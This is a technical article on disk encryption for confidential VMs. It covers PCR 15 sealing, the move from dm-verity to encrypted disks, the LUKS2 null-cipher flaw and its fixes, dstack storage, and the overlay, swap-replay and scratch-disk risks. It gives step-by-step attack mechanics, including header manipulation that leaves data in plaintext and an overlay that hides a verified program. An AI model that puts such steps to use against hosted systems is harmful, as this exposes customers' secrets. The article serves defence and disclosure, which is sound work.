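A VM usually opens its data disks after it has left the initramfs, so the stage barrier can't protect their keys. Another copy of the image would reach the same stage with the same values in PCRs 4, 7 and 11. Red Hat's analysis recommends sealing these keys to PCR 15 as well. When the VM unlocks its encrypted root, systemd extends PCR 15 with a value derived from the root disk's key. A copy of the image with a different root key therefore has a different value in PCR 15 and cannot open the data disk.

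The machine ID also goes into PCR 15, but it offers no protection by itself because an attacker can write any ID into /etc/machine-id. An attacker can also copy the filesystem's mount point, type, labels and UUIDs, which, according to systemd's manual, a service called systemd-pcrfs@ records. The program that opens the disk, systemd-cryptsetup, measures the disk's key, although Red Hat's analysis credits this to systemd-pcrfs@. An owner should check that this measurement is active before relying on PCR 15.

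This protection also requires that the host not have the root disk's key. If the host prepared the disk in advance, it can build a second one with the same key and labels, add its own login, and produce the same PCR 15 value.

### Moving from a verified disk to an encrypted one

When a VM creates its own encrypted volume, no outside party ever needs the key. But the VM has to start from something trustworthy before it can create the volume. In their FOSDEM talk *Full disk encryption for Confidential Computing guests*, Esposito and Kuznetsov (2026) proposed starting from a disk that dm-verity protects and moving to an encrypted one during the first boot.

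They described three ways to do this. The VM can copy all the data to the encrypted volume, which is simple but delays the boot. It can use an overlay, which leaves the original files on the verified disk and sends changes to the encrypted volume. Or it can use dm-clone, a Linux kernel layer that makes the encrypted volume usable immediately and copies the data in the background.

For most servers they favoured an overlay that covers only /usr, the directory with the operating system's programs:

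1. The kernel command line, or a signed extension of it, supplies the root hash of a separate /usr partition. A distributor can therefore ship one signed UKI for many images.
2. The initramfs opens /usr through dm-verity.
3. On the first boot, systemd-repart creates an empty encrypted root partition and seals its key to the vTPM. This is quick because there is no data to encrypt.
4. The VM places a writable overlay on /usr and stores the changes in the encrypted root.
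5. On later boots, the vTPM unseals the key and the VM finds its changes again.

An administrator can then install packages in the usual way, while the original programs still come from verified blocks. The root hash does not cover the changes. A verified /usr also does not prevent the host from supplying the root partition in advance. That partition could contain the host's own accounts and startup commands in /etc, and the genuine programs in /usr would accept those accounts and run those commands.

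dm-clone suits servers with several volumes, for which an administrator would otherwise have to manage one overlay each. Once it has copied everything, the owner can delete the verified original and recover the space. From then on dm-verity no longer checks any reads, so unless the encrypted volume has check values, a complete clone gives up protection that an overlay keeps for unchanged files.

Most of the missing software has appeared since the talk:

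| Part | At FOSDEM 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Check values for volumes that systemd-repart encrypts | Planned for systemd 260 | Released in version 260, March 2026 |
| Pinning a new volume until the VM mounts it | New feature | Released in version 260 |
| Persistent encrypted overlay | In development for /usr | Added to systemd by June 2026 |
| dm-clone during boot | No standard tools | Released in version 262, September 2026 |
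| Evidence of where the volume was created | Proposal | Still a proposal in June, absent from the August draft for version 262 |

Sinha reported in June that systemd supported the overlay through its extension mechanism. Version 261 includes services that merge extensions for the main system while the initramfs is still running, so the extensions can affect early parts of the boot. OpenNET's *Выпуск системного менеджера systemd 262* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a configuration file for dm-clone, /etc/clonetab, and a program that sets up the clones at boot.

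Distributors have to assemble these parts. Whittaker (2026) reported in *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements* that Debian accepted version 262 into its development branch on 22 September, the day of its release, and that Fedora prepared packages for Fedora 45. Enterprise customers may wait longer. Sinha said in June that no ready-made solution existed.

Systemd 261 also introduced a setting, RestrictFileSystemAccess=, that restricts the VM to running programs from signed dm-verity filesystems. According to the draft notes for version 262, the setting will extend to overlays, allowing programs to run from the verified layer but not from the writable one. This needs Linux 7.2 or newer. It would block a program planted in the overlay, but also any package the administrator installs there, so it suits servers with a fixed set of software better than general-purpose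 ones.

### What an unlocked disk proves

If the root disk opens, the vTPM holds the private key needed to unseal the disk key, and the selected PCRs had the values chosen by whoever sealed it. With a well-chosen policy, this also means that the vTPM released the key to the genuine initramfs. Opening the disk doesn't show who encrypted it, whether other copies of the key exist, or whether the data is intact or recent.

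A remote customer learns even less, because unlocking happens entirely between the VM and its vTPM. In RHEL 10, according to Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on Public Cloud Platforms with AMD SEV SNP*, the vTPM unlocks the root disk, the system starts, and the customer gains access. The customer can perform remote attestation only after that. A login prompt would look the same on an ordinary VM with no encryption, so the customer has to attest the VM before putting secrets on it.

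Attesting PCR 4 and PCR 7 would still not show that the root is encrypted. The RHEL 9.2 preview used the same image whether or not the customer chose encryption, and without encryption the root partition held an ordinary filesystem. The same shim and UKI started both kinds of disk, so the values in these registers did not depend on whether the root was encrypted.

PCR 15 can identify which root key the VM used. Because every VM has a different key, a verifier can't work out the expected value from the public image and has to record it while the VM is known to be sound. A later match shows that the VM opened a root with the same key as before, but it doesn't rule out that the host has known that key from the start.

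Involving the remote party in unlocking the disk closes much of this gap. In a Red Hat proposal for the All Systems Go! (2026) conference, the VM gets its disk key from a key broker, a server that releases the key only after verifying the VM's identity. At first boot, systemd-repart encrypts the root disk with a random key that the broker generates and stores. The VM requests the same key at later boots. A host that prepared its own volume would not know the broker's key, so that volume should fail to open.

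That argument assumes that if a volume opens, its data is encrypted with the broker's key. But the VM reads the encryption settings from the LUKS2 header, which the host can rewrite.

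## The LUKS2 null-cipher flaw in eight confidential computing systems

A host that rewrites the LUKS2 header can make a genuine VM store its secrets unencrypted. *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs*, published by the security company Trail of Bits on 30 October 2025, describes this flaw in eight systems built on technologies such as SEV-SNP and TDX. Typical uses of such systems include private AI inference and private blockchains.

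The flaw arises because the VM reads the encryption settings from a header that no measurement covers. The launch measurement and the attestation report are not affected. The host starts the right software, the verifier accepts the report, and the VM receives its disk key through an exchange like SNPGuard's before it reads the header.

### What the header contains

Cryptsetup is the standard Linux program for creating and opening LUKS disks. Its developer Milan Brož, who also questioned dm-verity's check_at_most_once option, wrote the format's specification. Brož (2022), in *LUKS2 On-Disk Format Specification*, divides the header into three areas:

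- **Binary header.** This 4,096-byte sector identifies the disk as LUKS2 and holds a sequence number and a checksum.
- **Metadata.** This area lists the disk's settings in JSON, a text format.
- **Key slots.** Each slot holds a wrapped copy of the volume key, which encrypts the data.

The disk has two copies of the binary header and the metadata, so cryptsetup can recover from accidental damage. If the copies differ, cryptsetup uses the one with the higher sequence number. The key slots have no second copy. The encrypted data follows the header and, in the specification's example, starts 4 MiB into the disk.

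The metadata names one cipher for each key slot and another for each data segment, the part of the disk that holds user data. It also contains a digest, a value calculated from the volume key. Cryptsetup opens a disk in four steps:

1. It derives a key from the passphrase and a salt in the header. The "passphrase" can also be a random key that the VM received after attestation.
2. It decrypts a key slot with the derived key and the slot's cipher. The result is a candidate for the volume key.
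3. It calculates the candidate's digest and compares it with the one in the header. A wrong passphrase normally fails here.
4. If the digests match, it sets up dm-crypt with the volume key and the data segment's cipher.

The digest confirms the volume key but not the cipher that will use it. The checksum covers the cipher names, but it is a SHA-256 hash without a secret key, so anyone who edits the header can recalculate it.

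### A cipher that does not encrypt

Cryptsetup accepts a null cipher, cipher_null-ecb, which ignores its key and returns the data unchanged. A LUKS disk that uses this cipher opens like any other, but its data is stored in plaintext.

The null cipher has legitimate uses. The cryptsetup developers write in the release notes for version 2.8.1 that people sometimes use it to create an empty container for later re-encryption. Their 2015 release notes also mention testing and the temporary state of a disk while cryptsetup encrypts its existing contents. When Trail of Bits reported the flaw, the developers replied that they had to keep the null cipher for backward compatibility.

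### Null key slots and null data segments

If a key slot uses the null cipher, its contents do not depend on the passphrase. An attacker can put a volume key of their choice in the slot and calculate the matching digest. Any passphrase then opens the disk, including a random key the attacker has never seen.

In this variant, the data segment can use AES-XTS instead of a null cipher, because the attacker knows the volume key and can decrypt whatever the VM writes. Checking only that the data cipher is AES would therefore miss the attack.

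The second variant leaves the key slot alone and changes only the data segment's cipher. The attacker needs a header created with the target VM's passphrase. A hostile host usually has one, since it stores the VM's disk. The VM unlocks the slot with its real passphrase, gets its real volume key and passes that key to the null cipher, which doesn't use it.

| | Null cipher on the key slot | Null cipher only on the data segment |
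|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Write access to the disk | Write access and a header made with the VM's passphrase |
| Which passphrase opens the disk | Any | The VM's own |
| Volume key | Chosen by the attacker | Genuine, but without effect |
| New data on the disk | Plain text, or encrypted with a key the attacker knows | Plain text |
| Cryptsetup 2.8.1 with a non-empty passphrase | Refuses to open the disk | Opens the disk |

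In both variants, the attacker also chooses what data the VM reads from the disk. According to dstack's advisory, the host could read WireGuard keys, which protect network connections, and could plant data that might compromise the running system.

When the host changes the header, it can read what the VM writes afterwards, but the change does not by itself expose data that the VM encrypted earlier under a genuine header. However, if the planted data lets the host take control of the VM, the host may also obtain the passphrase and decrypt the older data.

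Corgea's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used* reproduces the advisory for Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that runs groups of containers in confidential VMs. According to the advisory, Contrast trusted such a disk because of how it handled restarts. At startup, it looked for an existing LUKS volume. If it found one, it assumed that the VM had restarted and had earlier encrypted the volume with its own secret. It then treated opening the volume successfully as proof that the volume was protected.

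The key-broker proposal in the previous section similarly assumes that a volume prepared by the host will not open with the broker's key. A null key slot breaks that assumption unless the software rejects it. Comparing a hash of the volume key, as systemd can do for new volumes, should expose the first variant because the attacker's key is different. The second variant keeps the genuine key, so the comparison will not expose it if the hash depends only on the key.

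### The affected systems and the dates

Trail of Bits' list gives fixed versions for five of the eight systems. The repairs in the table are explained below.

| System | Fixed version | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oasis Protocol's ROFL | oasis-sdk 0.7.2 | Validation of header fields |
| Phala Network's dstack | 0.5.4 | Validation of header fields |
| Flashbots' tdx-init | 0.2.0 | Keyed check over the header |
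| Secret Network's secret-vm-ops | Not listed | Validation of header fields |
| Fortanix Salmiac | Not listed | Keyed check over the header |
| Edgeless Constellation | 2.24.0 | Validation of header fields |
| Edgeless Contrast | 1.12.1 (partial), 1.13.0 | New cryptsetup, then a check of the header in memory |
| Cosmian VM | Not listed | Validation of header fields |

Trail of Bits also notified Confidential Containers, whose developers replied that nobody was using the relevant code in production. They were still developing the project's persistent storage.

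Only two of the systems have CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for published vulnerabilities. CVE-2025-59054 covers dstack before version 0.5.4, and CVE-2025-58356 covers Constellation, which runs clusters of containers in confidential VMs. OSV's *GHSA-hq76-6gh2-5g4q* (2025) rates the Constellation flaw as high severity, at 8.3 out of 10.

The published dates for the flaw's discovery and fix conflict. Trail of Bits' timeline puts the discovery on 8 October 2025, the report to cryptsetup on 15 October and the release of cryptsetup 2.8.1 on 19 October. But dstack's advisory dates the discovery to 7 August and the report to 15 August. cryptsetup's commit log records the fix on 18 August and version 2.8.1 on 19 August, and a package changelog on Oracle's servers shows the update to that version on 3 September. The October dates for cryptsetup are therefore wrong, and the similar day numbers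 suggest that somebody wrote the wrong month.

The flaw also became public before Trail of Bits' article. *CVE-2025-59054* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 12 September as the publication date of the dstack vulnerability. The Constellation advisory followed on 27 October.

Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. But an attack could go unnoticed, because a disk with an altered header opens without an error and the host could restore the original header afterwards.

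### What cryptsetup changed

Cryptsetup's tools could not create a LUKS2 key slot with a null cipher, but they would open one made by other means. Since version 2.8.1, cryptsetup opens such a slot only with an empty passphrase, so a VM with a real disk key will reject it.

The developers had introduced the same rule for the older LUKS1 format in 2015, after a security bulletin from Qubes OS, an operating system that isolates programs in separate VMs. The bulletin described how an unusual LUKS header could bypass Anti Evil Maid, a Qubes tool for detecting tampering with an unattended computer.

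According to cryptsetup's manual, one cipher setting applies to both the data and the key slots in LUKS1, but only to the data in LUKS2. The old rule about key slots therefore also prevents null-encrypted data in LUKS1, but it does not prevent the second variant in LUKS2.

The maintainers told Trail of Bits that they had not designed LUKS to provide integrity in this setting, and their documentation supports this. Brož's specification warns that an attacker with access to the storage can change the encryption parameters or replace the whole header, and that the checksum detects only accidental damage. The 2015 release notes add that a properly configured system should get its integrity protection elsewhere.

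But the specification lists only lost access and corrupted data as possible results of such an attack. The null-cipher flaw also exposes new data, even though the format's primary goal is confidentiality. Developers who read the warning could easily have concluded that a hostile host might damage their disks but not read them.

LUKS2 does authenticate its re-encryption metadata. Trail of Bits mentions an earlier vulnerability, CVE-2021-4122, in which a manipulated header could make cryptsetup silently decrypt a whole disk during automatic recovery. For re-encryption, the specification now requires a digest that depends on the encryption keys and critical settings, and cryptsetup must verify it before opening the disk. An ordinary LUKS2 header has no such digest.

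Later versions have not filled this gap, as far as their release notes show. The notes for cryptsetup 2.8.6 (April 2026), 2.8.7 (July) and 2.8.8 (September) list neither a ban on null ciphers for data nor authentication of the whole LUKS2 header. According to cryptsetup's repository, version 2.8.8 was still the latest stable release in mid-October.

According to the July notes, the algorithm behind the volume-key digest can give the same result for keys of different lengths. The developers added a strict length check but postponed switching to a better algorithm because older software could not read the changed format.

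Cryptsetup can also open disks in Microsoft's BitLocker format, whose metadata does include a keyed check. On 29 August 2025, ten days after releasing version 2.8.1, the developers added code to verify it.

### Checking a copy of the header

Applications that use LUKS2 still have to check the header themselves, using a copy in the VM's encrypted memory. If a program checked the header on the disk and then asked cryptsetup to open that disk, cryptsetup would read the header again, and the host could return a sound header for the first read and a manipulated one for the second.

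Cryptsetup's detached-header mode prevents this. The VM copies the header into an in-memory filesystem, checks the copy, and then runs cryptsetup, which reads all settings from that copy. The disk then supplies only the encrypted data.

The same mistake can occur in administrative tools. When restoring a header from a backup, Cryptsetup used to validate the file and then reopen it, so an attacker in a specially prepared environment could replace the file in between. Version 2.8.8 opens the file only once.

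### Three ways to check it

#### A keyed check over the whole header

Trail of Bits recommends using a keyed check value, or message authentication code (MAC), where possible. The VM computes the MAC over the full header when it creates the disk, and verifies the MAC before each later opening. Any change to the header makes this check fail, even a change to a field not known to be dangerous.

Flashbots and Fortanix chose this method. According to its README, Flashbots' *tdx-init* stores a user's SSH key in the LUKS2 header and can read it from there when the VM starts. A MAC over the full header would detect a replaced SSH key, which a check of the cipher names would miss.

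Disks created before the update don't have a MAC, and the VM must calculate a new one whenever it makes a legitimate change, such as adding a key slot. A MAC also doesn't stop the host from restoring an old header together with its old MAC.

#### Validation of the fields

For existing disks, the VM can instead read the metadata and accept only permitted values. Trail of Bits' sample program requires exactly one key slot and one data segment, both using AES-XTS, and requires Argon2id to derive a key from the passphrase. It rejects flags on the data segment and any tokens, which are entries that describe other ways to obtain a passphrase.

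This excludes both null-cipher variants. If the key slot uses AES, an attacker who doesn't know the VM's passphrase cannot create a slot from which the VM will unlock a volume key the attacker chose. If the data segment also uses AES, the VM encrypts its data with a key the attacker doesn't have.

The check catches only the settings its rules cover. Searching for "cipher_null", as a diagnostic command in dstack's advisory does, finds this flaw but not other dangerous settings. The Contrast advisory lists weak ciphers and automatic re-encryption as remaining risks. Even the sample program doesn't check the data's position or the sector size, so a host could still change those fields to corrupt what the VM reads.

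At least five of the eight projects chose validation, probably in part because it works with disks that customers already have. Contrast's developers first adopted cryptsetup 2.8.1, which blocked only the first variant. Contrast 1.13.0 then added a check of a detached header and integrity protection for the stored data.

Integrity protection for the data cannot replace the header check, because the LUKS2 header also determines whether the disk's sectors have check values. A host that can forge a header can leave those values out.

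#### Measuring the header

The third method lets the verifier decide whether to accept the header's settings. The VM measures the header into a run-time register or PCR before it requests the disk key. A key server can then withhold the key if the settings are not on its approved list, and a vTPM can do the same through a sealing policy.

The VM has to remove the salts and digests from the measured copy because they differ from disk to disk, and the verifier would otherwise need a separate expected value for every disk. The remaining fields identify the disk's configuration, such as its ciphers and number of key slots, but not the individual disk.

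None of the seven repairs in Trail of Bits' list uses this method. Dstack's advisory proposed it as a short-term solution, with a MAC to follow, but the project chose field validation instead. Measurement lets an owner change the rules for many VMs in one place, but every verifier must know the approved configurations and compare the extra register. A measurement gives no protection unless the key policy checks it, as with the added command line on Amazon's instances.

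### Why old images must lose their keys

After the VM image is updated, a hostile host can still boot the old image with a manipulated disk. Any key server that still accepts the old image's measurement will deliver the key, as with outdated versions of Amazon's attestable images.

Trail of Bits therefore tells everyone who checks attestation reports, including clients that send data directly to the VM, to reject versions that predate the fix. An older image could write those clients' data to an unencrypted disk.

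An update also cannot show whether the host exploited the flaw earlier. Dstack's diagnostic command shows whether the current header contains a null cipher, but the host controls that header and may have changed it back. An owner who suspects that the host used the flaw would have to replace any passwords and keys that the VM wrote to the disk before the update.

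## dstack: writable layers, swap and scratch disks beside a verified root

A server with a read-only operating system still needs somewhere to write its logs, downloads and working files. dstack, one of the eight systems with the null-cipher flaw, is an open-source framework for running Docker containers (applications packaged with the files they need) in Intel TDX machines. Its README lists the AI services OpenRouter and NEAR AI among its users. dstack's root filesystem never changes, and persistent data goes to a second, encrypted disk.

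### Where dstack keeps its data

zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* covers the boot images and the disk encryption tool as they stood in May and June 2025. The host starts QEMU with a kernel, an initramfs and a command line that contains the root hash. The TDX register RTMR[2] records the command line, and the initramfs opens the root through dm-verity. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, describe a newer variant called dstack-capsule. It puts the root hash in a UKI, which the boot process measures into RTMR[1].

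Once the root is mounted, the VM prepares its writable storage:

1. It copies its configuration files from a folder on the host into /dstack.
2. It extends RTMR[3] with identifiers for the application and this instance, and with the hash of app-compose.json. That file lists the containers to run and can include a script that runs before they start.
3. It requests its keys from dstack's key management service, which first checks an attestation report, or from a local key provider that runs in Intel SGX.
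4. On the first boot, it formats the data disk with LUKS2 and AES-XTS. It then unlocks the disk and mounts a ZFS filesystem from it.
5. Docker starts the containers.

| Data | Location | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Read-only root disk | dm-verity, but the host can read it |
| Application keys | /dstack, in memory | The processor's memory encryption |
| Secret environment variables | Host folder, then /dstack | Encrypted until the VM has its keys |
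| Container images and application data | Data disk | LUKS2, with a key for this application and instance |
| Container logs | Available through a log address | No end-to-end encryption |
| Console output | Host | None |

The VM saves the keys in /dstack before it opens the data disk, and the root is read-only, so at that point the keys can only be in memory. Docker also needs writable storage for its images. Phala, the company behind dstack, states that data written inside Docker persists in encrypted form, which suggests that this storage is on the data disk.

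Neither the compose format that zkSecurity lists nor the deployment interface in Phala's *Provision DStack app* has a setting for swap, the disk space that Linux uses when memory runs short. A startup script could still create swap in a dstack VM. A swap file on the data disk would have the same encryption as the other files there.

In *Dstack*, Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) explain that the key service derives the disk key from its own root key and the identifiers of the application and the instance. The derivation doesn't use the processor's keys, so the owner can move the disk to another machine. A new version of the application can also open the disk once a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) approves that version. The data is therefore only as safe as the service's root key and the contract's rules.

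An application can also run without an instance identifier. With this derivation, all its copies would then have the same disk key, and the host could attach one copy's disk to another copy.

dm-verity can't protect the encrypted application volumes because they are writable, although Zhou and colleagues mention both in the same passage. The formatting command that zkSecurity prints doesn't request check values either. ZFS partly fills this gap by storing each block's checksum in the block that points to it, so it should detect if the host garbles a sector or returns an older one. It can't detect if the host restores the whole disk to an earlier state, and Zhou and colleagues leave that defence to application developers. Customers can also choose ext4, which keeps no checksums of file contents.

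In dstack-capsule, several groups of containers share one VM. Each group has its own ZFS storage, encrypted with AES-256-GCM, which adds check values to detect altered data. Yang and colleagues published no storage benchmarks because the virtual disks in their test setup would have distorted the results.

#### Logs and a way around the encryption

Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* lists the host as untrusted, but the command line in zkSecurity's audit sends a dstack VM's console output to a serial port that the host can read, as in SNPGuard's example. Since April 2026, dstack's VM manager on the host has kept the serial logs across restarts, according to dstack's *Releases*.

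Phala warns that container logs are not end-to-end encrypted. If the logs are public, anyone who works out their address from the instance identifier can read them. Public logs are on by default in the deployment interface and off by default in Phala's plug-in for Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers. An inference server that logs its prompts could therefore publish them, even though its disk is encrypted.

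zkSecurity also found the QEMU guest agent in the production image. This program normally lets a host read and write files inside a VM, so the host would not need the disk key. Because the agent was part of the verified root, the measurements would have matched. Phala addressed the audit's findings in version 0.5.3.

### Containers and models that the measurement only names

The hash of app-compose.json covers the file's text, but not the software it refers to. Phala's Terraform example runs the container image `nginx:stable`, and the README's example runs `vllm/vllm-openai:latest`. Both names are tags, which the publisher can move to a new image at any time, so two VMs with the same value in RTMR[3] can run different programs.

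The host may be able to exploit this. zkSecurity's audit lists the address of the Docker registry, the server that supplies images, among the settings the host provides, but elsewhere says the address is in the measured compose file. If the host controls the address, it can answer a request for `nginx:stable` with its own image.

Owners can prevent this by specifying each image by its SHA-256 digest. The measured text then includes the digest, and Docker rejects a download that doesn't match it. A verifier who sees only a tag in the compose file should treat that container as unmeasured.

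The README's example also names its language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without a hash or a revision. The inference server downloads the weights when it starts, so the report commits to the model's name but not its files. Tinfoil's Modelwrap avoids this by putting the root hash of the weights in the measured configuration.

### Kinds of writable storage

Google Cloud's operating system for containers divides its storage differently. According to the *Disks and file system overview*, /etc and /tmp are in memory and lose their contents at shutdown, and programs can't run directly from /tmp. Docker's directory is persistent, and programs can run from it, so container software is in the writable part of the system, outside the read-only root.

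The table shows what a hostile host can do with each kind of storage. The memory row applies to a VM with no swap on disk. "Garble" means the host can damage encrypted data but can't choose what it decrypts to.

| Storage | Contents in the measurement? | Can the host read it? | Can the host alter it? | Can the host replay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory or overlay in memory | No | No | No | No |
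| Overlay on an encrypted disk | No | No | Can garble it, undetected without check values | Yes |
| Encrypted data disk | No | No | Can garble it, undetected without check values | Yes |
| Plain swap | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swap with a random key for each boot | No | No | Can garble it | Within one boot |
| Plain scratch disk | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scratch disk with a random key for each boot | No | No | Can garble it | Within one boot |
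| Crash dump on a plain disk | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model cache on an encrypted disk | Only if measured code checks it against a measured hash | No | Can garble it | Yes, unless the VM checks every read |
| Attention state on a plain disk | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A measurement can cover the type of storage even when it can't cover the contents. In the container system ROFL, the owner states the kind and size of the disk in a manifest, and Oasis' *Resources* warns that changing either gives the application a different identity. A verifier can then tell that the VM should have a persistent disk.

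### How an overlay hides a verified program

An overlay combines a read-only lower layer with a writable upper layer so that programs see a single directory tree. *Sealing with composefs* (2026) explains that when a program opens a file, Linux looks in the upper layer first and uses the lower layer only if the file isn't there.

Suppose the verified root contains /usr/bin/proxy, which receives customers' prompts, and the upper layer is on an encrypted disk that survives restarts. An attacker who gains administrator rights once can do the following:

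1. The attacker writes a modified program to /usr/bin/proxy. Linux puts it in the upper layer, and the original stays on the verified disk.
2. The VM restarts. The firmware, kernel, command line and root hash are unchanged, so the launch measurement and the boot registers have their expected values.
3. The VM unlocks the encrypted disk and mounts the overlay.
4. The system starts /usr/bin/proxy and gets the attacker's version.
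5. A customer requests an attestation report, finds that it matches, and sends a prompt to the modified program.

dm-verity reports no error because the kernel never reads the original program's blocks. Its guarantee still holds for every block that comes from the verified disk, but the program now comes from elsewhere. The attacker can also delete a file, for example one with firewall rules. Linux then records the deletion in the upper layer and hides the original.

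On Amazon's attestable images, a restart removes such changes because they exist only in memory. In a persistent overlay they survive the restart, so an attacker needs to break in only once. A host that knows the disk's key, for instance because it prepared the disk in advance, can make the changes without breaking in.

Measuring the upper layer would not help much. The VM could extend a register with the layer's hash at each boot, but every log entry or installed package would change the hash, so the verifier would have no fixed value to compare it with.

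#### The same effect inside a container

Docker builds each container's filesystem similarly, from read-only image layers and a writable layer that normally lasts until somebody deletes the container. If an attacker replaces a program inside a running dstack container, the altered copy can survive a restart. RTMR[3] keeps the same value because the compose file hasn't changed. Pinning the image by its digest doesn't prevent this, because the digest identifies only the read-only layers.

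Docker Compose's `read_only: true` option makes a container's own filesystem read-only. On dstack, the hash in RTMR[3] covers this setting, so a verifier can require it. With the option set, the application needs separate volumes for its data, and these should not contain programs.

#### Limiting what an overlay can replace

A builder can avoid covering program directories with an overlay. For Azure Linux images, Microsoft's *Verity Image Recommendations* advises creating a writable partition and redirecting particular files and directories to it with symbolic links. The links are on the verified disk, so an attacker can change the contents of the redirected paths but can't redirect others, such as /usr/bin.

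In version 2.2.0 of Constellation, which Poll described in *Constellation 💖 mkosi*, only the state of the container manager Kubernetes was on a writable encrypted disk, and dm-verity protected everything else. This suits a system with one fixed purpose. A server on which administrators install packages needs more persistent writable storage, so Red Hat's engineers proposed a persistent overlay for /usr.

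If an overlay is necessary, the VM can forbid programs from running directly from the upper layer. This doesn't stop scripts, because a verified interpreter such as Python can read a script there as ordinary data and run it. It also doesn't protect configuration files, where one altered line may be enough to redirect a service's traffic.

composefs, a Linux tool for sharing files between system images, checks individual files instead of a whole disk. A read-only image lists the names, permissions and expected hashes of all files, while their contents are in a separate directory. The kernel compares each file with its hash, using a feature called fs-verity that works like dm-verity for single files. If the measured state also covers the image, the contents can be on an ordinary writable disk. But this protects only files that the image lists. If the builder adds a writable upper layer, a file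 placed there still hides the verified one.

### Keeping writes in memory

Keeping files in encrypted memory protects them from the host but leaves less memory for programs. SNPGuard copies whole directories into memory at boot, while an in-memory overlay stores only new and changed files. But Linux copies a whole file into the overlay's upper layer the first time a program modifies it, so changing one byte of a 1 GB database file uses 1 GB of memory.

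A VM with 64 GB of memory, the size Yang and colleagues used in their tests, has 22 GB left if its programs need 32 GB and its container images take up 10 GB. If the server writes 50 KB of logs per second, the logs grow by 4.32 GB a day and fill the remaining memory in about five days.

If the VM also keeps the model from the README's example in memory, the weights take up at least 14 GB (seven billion parameters at two bytes each). That leaves 8 GB, which would hold less than two days of logs. Capping the logs at 1 GB by deleting old entries would stop their growth, but the images and weights would still need 24 GB. An owner might therefore keep temporary files and short logs in memory, put the weights on a read-only disk with dm-verity, and use an encrypted disk for data that must survive a restart.

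### Swap: protected memory on the host's disk

When memory runs short, Linux can write pages that programs haven't used recently to a swap area and read them back later. The VM's kernel reads and writes these pages in decrypted form, so if it writes one to unencrypted swap, the host gets a readable copy. That page may contain a prompt, a password or a program's private key. A verifier can't tell from attestation whether the VM uses swap unless the measured configuration determines it.

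Directories that hold files in memory normally use tmpfs, a filesystem whose pages Linux can also move to swap. If an owner keeps secret files in tmpfs and then adds a plain swap disk, Linux may write those files to the host's storage.

Talos, a Linux distribution for Kubernetes, disables swap by default. Sidero Labs, which develops Talos, recommends encrypting any swap device because swap contains memory pages. Sidero's example sets up 4 GiB of swap with a static key. Anyone who obtains that key can also decrypt pages that the host copied during earlier boots.

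A random key for each boot avoids this, because nothing in swap has to survive a restart. The VM generates the key in memory when it starts and never saves it. IBM's *Setting up an encrypted swap disk* describes a setup that runs at startup, including in VMs that use Secure Execution, IBM's technology for confidential VMs.

#### Returning an old page during the same boot

A random key keeps swapped pages secret but doesn't make them fresh. With AES-XTS, the encryption of a page depends on the key, the contents and the position on the disk. All three can be valid for an old page:

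1. A program has a page that marks a customer's session as active. The kernel encrypts the page and writes it to position 500 in the swap area, and the host keeps a copy.
2. The kernel reads the page back. The customer logs out, and the program marks the session as closed.
3. The kernel later swaps the page out again and happens to reuse position 500.
4. The program needs the page, and the host returns its old copy. The key and the position are the same, so the page decrypts correctly and the session is active again.

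If position 500 previously held a different program's page, the host could return that page, and the kernel would put one program's data into another program's memory. The host sees only ciphertext, so it would have to guess which page is useful from the timing of reads and writes. That makes a targeted attack difficult, but returning an old page could still crash a program or corrupt its results.

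To prevent this, the kernel has to keep the check values in the VM's encrypted memory, with one keyed value for the latest version of each page, because the host can also replay values stored on the disk. For 8 GiB of swap, 32-byte values take up 64 MiB, the same as the first hash level of a dm-verity tree for a disk of that size. The kernel needs no higher levels because the host can't change these values.

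Linux's dm-integrity normally stores its check values on disk, but it also accepts a separate device for them. A builder could place that device in the VM's memory and recreate it at each boot.

#### Swap that never reaches a disk

Linux can also compress pages and keep them in memory, using a virtual swap device called zram. Flatcar's *Managing swap space* suggests a device as large as the VM's memory, up to 8 GB, because most memory contents compress well. This size limits how much uncompressed data the device can hold, but doesn't reserve memory in advance. In Flatcar's example, a 1 GB device holding 4 KB of data uses 12 KB of memory.

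If 8 GB of pages compress to 3 GB, the VM gains 5 GB of memory. It gains almost nothing from data that is already compressed. A similarly named feature, zswap, holds compressed pages in memory as a cache for swap on disk, so those pages can still reach the host.

| Arrangement | Can the host read pages? | Can the host return an old page? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | No | No | Linux kills programs when memory runs out |
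| Compressed swap in memory | No | No | Processor time, with a gain that depends on the data |
| Disk swap with a random key for each boot | No | Yes, during the same boot | Disk space, encryption and slow reads |
| The same, with check values in memory | No | No, the check fails | Also about 64 MiB of memory for 8 GiB of swap |

Running without swap is the simplest choice for a server with predictable memory needs. Compressed swap handles short peaks without involving the host. Disk swap with check values in memory makes sense only if the VM needs much more space than compression can provide.

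dstack's default filesystem is another reason to keep swap in memory. Proxmox, a company that makes software for running VMs, strongly recommends against putting swap on a ZFS volume, because deadlocks could freeze the system.

### Scratch disks, crash dumps and spilled caches

Many clouds offer VMs a fast local disk for temporary data. Customers often use it for swap, temporary files from sorting, and download caches because they don't need to keep this data. But temporary data can be as sensitive as permanent data, and the disk is in the host's machine. The VM should encrypt it with a new random key at each boot, as with swap.

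The VM should also create a new filesystem on the scratch disk every time instead of mounting what it finds there. EROFS's *Image filesystem* shows that two commands can prepare an ext4 disk that crashes a kernel, one setting the filesystem to panic on errors and the other damaging its root directory. The page also reports 51 open ext4 bugs from an automated testing project in 2025, some of which an attacker might exploit. A host gains little from crashing a VM, but a bug that let the host run code in the VM's kernel would be far more serious.

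When a program crashes, Linux can save its memory to a file for debugging, and after a kernel crash a second kernel can save the whole VM's memory. A full crash dump may contain the disk keys, so writing it to an unencrypted partition could also expose the encrypted disks. Production systems should turn dumps off or write them only to encrypted storage. If a dump goes to a remote server, the VM has to encrypt the connection and verify the recipient.

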